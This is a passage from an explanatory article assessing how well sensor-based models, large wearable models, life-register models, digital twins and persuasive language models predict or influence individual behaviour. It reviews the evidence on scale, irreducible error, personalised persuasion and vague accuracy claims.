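| Model | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always "normal" | 0.18 | 55% |
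| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 62% |
| Transformer trained on the phone data | 0.58 | 64% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.44 | 60% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.44 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.44 | 60% |

The language models received the phone data as a text table. More than tripling the size of Qwen3 made no difference, and neither did switching to GPT-4.1. Without examples, the two Qwen3 models in the results table labeled every week normal, while GPT-4.1 labeled nearly every week mild. They reached 0.44 only after the researchers gave them an earlier record with its correct answer, chosen because it was recent or similar. Such different models may have reached the same score by mostly copying the example's answer, which would make them similar to the no-change baseline but with more computation. The scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

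Information about the individual mattered more than the choice of model. Giving the neural networks the student's identity as an input raised their macro-F1 by more than 0.3, about twice the gap between the transformer and the language models. Stronger language models have come out since GPT-4.1, but to predict better, they would have to use a signal in the sensor readings that the tested models did not detect.

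Evidence from one newer system suggests that dividing the work among several copies of a model can help where using a larger model does not. *OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether a person's symptoms had improved, stayed the same or worsened over at least 50 days. The system receives the person's questionnaire score from the start of the period and two weeks of phone and watch data from each end. Four separately prompted copies of the model compare sleep, activity, movement between places and phone use at the start and end, using notes from published research on how each relates to symptoms. Another copy combines their reports, and a final one estimates how the person would now answer the questionnaire. The researchers did not train the system on any other participants' answers.

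| Method | Depression, GLOBEM (124 people) | Anxiety, GLOBEM | Depression, College Experience (40 people) | Anxiety, College Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "stable" | 45% | 42% | 40% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 with one plain prompt | 45% | 42% | 40% | 33% |
| Best model trained on labelled data | 47% | 44% | 48% | 47% |
| OAK-Mind | 56% | 45% | 52% | 48% |

With a single prompt, GPT-5.4 was no more accurate than a constant guess. OAK-Mind was right for about 14 more of the 124 people on depression, but only about four more on anxiety. Few methods in this field do as well when tested on new people, as OAK-Mind was here. But the models trained on labelled data had only 290 examples from GLOBEM, so they were weak baselines.

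The starting score may explain part of the gain, as it did in the South Korean study of two-week changes. None of the paper's comparisons used the starting score alone, so they don't show how much the phone and watch data added.

### Watch data from five million people

Language models learn mainly from text, so a large model trained on sensor data is a fairer test of the effect of size. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SensorFM, a model built at Google and trained on more than a trillion minutes of watch data from five million people. SensorFM learned by filling in hidden parts of a day's record, so it needed no health labels. The researchers then fitted a simple linear model to SensorFM's internal features for each of 35 tasks, using labelled data from 13,985 other people.

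The researchers compared four sizes of SensorFM, increasing the number of parameters and the number of people in the training data together, each by roughly a thousandfold from smallest to largest. All the results are for people whose data was not used to fit the linear models. The last column shows results for a conventional model that used summary features from the watch along with age, sex, body mass index and race.

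| What the model estimated | Smallest SensorFM | Largest SensorFM | Conventional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (r) | 0.72 | 0.92 | Not applicable |
| Insulin resistance score (r) | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Depressive symptoms, PHQ-8 (r) | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| High blood pressure (AUC) | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| At least mild depression (AUC) | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

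Scale clearly improved predictions, by nearly as much for mental health as for physical health. From the smallest model to the largest, the average AUC rose by 0.06 across the five yes-or-no tasks on mental health and by 0.07 across the eight on heart, lung and metabolic health. This is good evidence that the strong forecast's first assumption holds when a model has the right kind of training data.

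The accuracy is less impressive than the trend. A correlation of 0.45 explains 20% of the variance in depressive symptoms, compared with 17% for the conventional model. Predictions with that correlation place about 65 people in 100 on the correct side of the median, compared with 60 for the smallest SensorFM.

Each of the last two tenfold increases in scale raised the correlation for depressive symptoms by about 0.05. Eight billion people is 1,600 times the five million in the training data, or about 3.2 more tenfold increases. If each added the same amount, watch data from everyone on Earth would raise the correlation to about 0.62, which would explain about 38% of the variance. This projection is crude, and a model that also had messages or location could do better. But it suggests that adding more watch data alone would leave most of the differences in reported depression unexplained.

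Each participant also had only one label per task, so the results describe differences between people. Narayanswamy and colleagues caution that they have not shown their model can follow changes within one person.

In *Beyond Sensor Data* (2025), Apple researchers Erturk, Kamran and colleagues tested predictions of states that change over time. They trained a model on 2.5 billion hours of data from about 162,000 people. They then combined this model with an earlier one of the watch's optical pulse signal and compared the two together with a baseline that used weekly averages, their spread and basic demographics.

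| What the model detected | Baseline AUC | Combined AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A history of depression | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| A history of diabetes | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| A week during or just after pregnancy | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| A week around a respiratory infection | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| A week during or after an injury | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The first two rows cover people's histories, and the last three cover particular weeks. The largest gains were for pregnancy and infection, which both change the body directly. A person whose mood drops may show no such change, or one that could have many other causes. Erturk and colleagues didn't test a weekly measure of mood, so their results can't show whether the same approach would detect a bad week.

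Even the weekly results partly reflect differences between people. For pregnancy, the researchers added 24,225 women who were not pregnant, and for infection, they added about 83,000 people who never reported one. A model could therefore raise its score by recognising who was likely to become pregnant or report an infection, without identifying when the change happened.

Predictions can improve an assistant's answers without being very accurate. Narayanswamy and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write health summaries for 31 real people, with or without SensorFM's predictions. Four doctors preferred the summaries that used the predictions, without knowing which ones those were. They found no detectable difference between summaries based on the predictions and those based on the person's laboratory results. The doctors judged qualities such as relevance and safety, and a summary can score well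 on these even if a prediction behind it is somewhat wrong.

### What thousands of facts about a child could not predict

The Fragile Families Challenge tested whether detailed records make lives predictable. It used data from a study of several thousand American families with a child born around 2000. Researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and the children, visited homes and tested the children's abilities. The 160 teams received 12,942 features covering birth to age nine and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including grades, eviction and a parent's layoff.

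In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020), the best entries explained about 20% of the variance in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. They did only modestly better than a regression with four variables chosen by an expert. The best R² for grades, 0.19, means that the typical error was only 10% smaller than the error from guessing the average, since √(1 − 0.19) = 0.9.

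*Machine Learning Models … Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the organisers happened to pick six difficult outcomes. It uses the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from honours classes to household income. The researchers trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome and tested the best one on families whose data had not been used to select it.

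Most of the 484 outcomes were not very predictable, though some were much more predictable than others. Even for the most predictable ones, the elaborate procedure usually did little better than a very simple one. But Cantrell and colleagues had only 2,121 families because they kept the other half of the data for a final check. Their results show what standard methods can achieve with that many families, and predictions might be better with a much larger sample.

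### Errors that data can and cannot remove

Lundberg and colleagues separate the two possibilities mathematically. Let X be everything recorded about a person, Y the outcome and f(X) the model's prediction. The average squared error is then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The first term on the right is irreducible error, the variation in outcomes among people whose records are identical. The second is learning error, the gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for those people.

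For example, a large group of children might have identical records at age nine. If half have a grade average of 3.4 at age 15 and half have 2.2, the best possible prediction for each child is 2.8. That prediction is off by 0.6 each time, which gives an irreducible squared error of 0.36. A model that predicts 3.0 adds a learning error of 0.04. Data on more children could remove the 0.04, but the 0.36 would remain unless someone recorded a fact that separated the two halves.

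To find out what such facts might be, the researchers interviewed 40 families from the study, many chosen because the Challenge's best model had been badly wrong about the child's grades. Bella had a happy childhood, but after the survey at age nine her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles usually did well at his online school, but in the one term that counted, he worked in the basement and played video games. His grades that term averaged 1.75, compared with a prediction of 3.15.

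Other relevant facts were already true at age nine. The survey did not record that an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning during a difficult period. Hennessey had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options, but that answer did not show that the two fought physically.

| Source of error | Case | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people to learn from | 12,942 features and 2,121 training families | Data on more people |
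| A relevant fact nobody recorded | Lola's neighbour | More kinds of data about each person |
| A fact recorded too coarsely | Hennessey's answer about her mother | More detailed data about each person |
| An event after the forecast | The death of Bella's father | A later forecast |

Passive sensing could help with the middle two rows, since messages might reveal a helpful neighbour or a violent argument that a survey missed. It could also help with the last row by allowing frequent updates to the forecast. A laptop would have recorded Charles's games during the term, and Bella's phone would have shown within days that something had changed. But updating a forecast means predicting over a shorter period, and a record that ended at age nine could not have included either event.

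The table also shows why more data about each person can make predictions worse. 12,942 yes-or-no features allow 2^12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Each new feature may separate people who used to look identical. This reduces irreducible error but leaves fewer similar people to learn from, which is much less of a problem for a company with millions of users than for a survey of a few thousand families.

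Interviews after the event can't measure how much each source contributed to the total error, and families may overestimate the influence of memorable events. The researchers did not find a small set of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. The relevant facts differed between families, which favours broad records such as messages or screenshots over a longer questionnaire.

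### Registers of a whole country

Life2vec avoids much of the sample-size problem by using registers that cover the population of Denmark. *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens et al., 2024) represents each person's jobs, income, addresses and medical diagnoses as a sequence of events, and trains a transformer on the sequences much as one would train it on sentences. The model did better than simpler methods at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years.

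News reports gave the model's accuracy as 78%, but about half the people in the test group had died, a far higher share than in the real population. If 2% of a group died within four years, and the model were right about 78% of both those who died and those who survived, about 93% of the people it flagged as likely to die would survive. Their death rate of about 7% would still be more than three times the base rate, which could be valuable to an insurer.

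Early death is also relatively easy for such a model to predict because illness often leaves years of diagnoses in the register. Large samples help most when the cause is already in the data, since they can't include an accident that hasn't happened yet.

### Digital twins of survey respondents

Most unforeseen events don't affect predictions of survey answers, because a model can predict how a person will answer a question now. Researchers have given language models long records of people's earlier answers and prompted the models to respond as those people. A model used this way is often called a digital twin.

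Early results suggest that models predict people's answers better when given detailed data about them. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. The model's answers to a standard social survey matched the participants' answers 85% as often as the participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. A version given only demographic details reached 71%. This measure adjusts for people's own inconsistency, which more data about them would not remove.

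A larger test in 2025 had less favourable results. Toubia, Gui and colleagues collected answers to about 500 questions from 2,058 Americans for a dataset called *Twin-2K-500*. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, by Peng, Gui and colleagues, compared digital twins built from such data with their human counterparts on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The correlation between the twins' answers and those of their counterparts averaged only about 0.2. Detailed personal data helped the twins rank people relative to one another, but did little to improve their predictions of a person's exact answers.

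The results are compatible because the two studies measured accuracy differently. If 80% of people agree with a statement, a twin that always agrees will match 80% of them without identifying who disagrees. Predicting the common answer for everyone does not raise the correlation across people. The new studies also included questions about unfamiliar situations, whereas many standard survey questions concern settled opinions that a two-hour interview is likely to touch on.

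### Predicting an action and causing it

Better prediction would not automatically give a company more influence over its users. If Ana is going to buy running shoes on Saturday anyway, a model can predict her purchase perfectly, but an advert won't change what she does. If Ben has a 5% chance of buying a pair without an advert and a 10% chance with one, his purchase is hard to predict, but the advert doubles his chance of buying. To influence people, a company has to know how they would respond to different messages, and it can learn this only by trying those messages.

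In May 2017, *The Australian* reported, citing a leaked Facebook document, that company executives in Australia had told an advertiser that Facebook could identify moments when teenagers felt "insecure", "worthless" or in need of a confidence boost. Facebook replied that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state, and that the analysis was based on anonymous, aggregated data and had never been used to target adverts. The document shows that Facebook staff saw commercial value in such inferences, but not that the inferences were accurate or that adverts timed by them would have worked.

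Later that year, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues published a field test in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*. Facebook did not let advertisers choose people by personality, so the researchers selected audiences by Likes associated with a trait. In one campaign, for a beauty retailer, they showed adverts in an extraverted or introverted style to both extraverted and introverted audiences. People who saw an advert that matched their audience's personality were about 1.5 times as likely to buy something.

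The campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, or one per 8,000 people. If the matched and mismatched adverts reached equal numbers of people, the matching brought roughly five extra purchases per 100,000 people. A large advertiser could profit from that, but the effect on any one person is very small.

In *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) questioned whether the matching caused even that difference. Facebook's software selects which members of an audience see each advert, favouring those it predicts will respond. The people who saw the two adverts may therefore have differed in ways unrelated to personality. If the software showed the matched adverts to keener shoppers, those adverts would have sold more even if the matching had no psychological effect. Matz and colleagues replied that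 this was very unlikely to explain their results, but they had not randomly assigned individuals to adverts, which is the standard way to rule it out.

### Persuasion by language models

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues randomly assigned 900 people to debate either a human or GPT-4, and gave some opponents basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. MoveTheNeedle.news's *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026) reports that GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than human opponents in about 64% of the pairings where the two were not equally persuasive. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not reliably more persuasive than humans.

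Other experiments tested more directly what personal data adds, by comparing tailored and untailored messages from the same model. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested political messages written by GPT-4 in an experiment with 8,587 people. The messages changed opinions, but those tailored to the reader's characteristics were no more persuasive on average than the others. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages matched to personality did better, though mostly in how persuasive participants rated them.

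*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports the largest experiment, in which nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom each talked to one of 19 models. Personalisation changed opinions by less than one percentage point on average. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the most persuasive models were those that put the most information into their arguments.

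These experiments give more reason to worry about persuasive AI in general than about AI that predicts individuals, because a model can change opinions by giving everyone the same well-supported argument. But the experiments mostly used a short list of facts about each person and a single conversation. None tested an assistant with years of a user's messages, which would show whom the user trusts and which arguments had worked before. The small effect of personalisation may not carry over to that situation.

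An assistant can also influence behaviour without persuading anyone. If it predicts that Ana will go to the gym at six, books the class and sends a reminder, she is more likely to go, and its forecast will look more accurate. Zuboff's argument applies even if the original prediction was poor. Researchers could measure the effect by having the assistant record its predictions but not act on them on randomly chosen days.

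### What a forecast must name

On 12 November 2026, the New York company millionways introduced Thorsten-4, which it calls a "Large Psychology Model". Businesses can feed it interviews, emails or calls to build a profile of someone and simulate that person's responses. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, the company reports "90% predictive accuracy" after checking the model against psychological assessments and people's later behaviour.

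Nobody can test an accuracy figure in a forecast of AI that models its users without knowing what the model predicts (the target), how far ahead it predicts (the horizon), which people it applies to (the population), and what a simple guess would score (the baseline).

| Detail | As reported for Thorsten-4 | A version that someone could test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | How humans "think, decide and act" | Whether a customer who complains will cancel |
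| Horizon | None given | Within 30 days of the complaint |
| Population | Research with more than 7,000 participants | Customers of companies that supplied no training data |
| Baseline | None given | A rule based on earlier complaints and time as a customer |

Matching a psychological assessment and predicting later behaviour are different tasks, and one percentage can't describe accuracy at both. How common the outcome is matters just as much. In the Fragile Families data, only 6% of families faced eviction, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) … for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes*. Always answering "no eviction" would be 94% accurate, so a model with 90% accuracy would do worse than that. For an event that happens half the time, 90% accuracy would be far better than the 50% expected from guessing.

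The company's financial claim has a similar gap. It cites a 37% return for a trading product based on the model, but that return was measured in testing, before trading costs. An unnamed hedge fund has reportedly used the product to trade a $50 million portfolio since the second quarter of 2026, but the company reported no return for that portfolio at the launch.

Harari's forecast can also be put in this form, with the person's own prediction as the baseline for "better than they know themselves." Researchers could ask people on Sunday to forecast their mood ratings for the following Friday, and have a model forecast the same ratings from a year of their phone and watch data. Few studies have made this comparison. In the one with camera glasses, the volunteer predicted their own next actions about as well as the strongest models did, but the comparison covered only 24 moments.

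The sceptical forecast needs the same details, since almost any result is consistent with "life outcomes are hard to predict". A testable version might be that no model using only records from before age ten will explain more than 30% of the variance in grades at 15 in families it was not trained on, even if it was trained on a million others. Data from a national school register linked to health and income records could disprove this.
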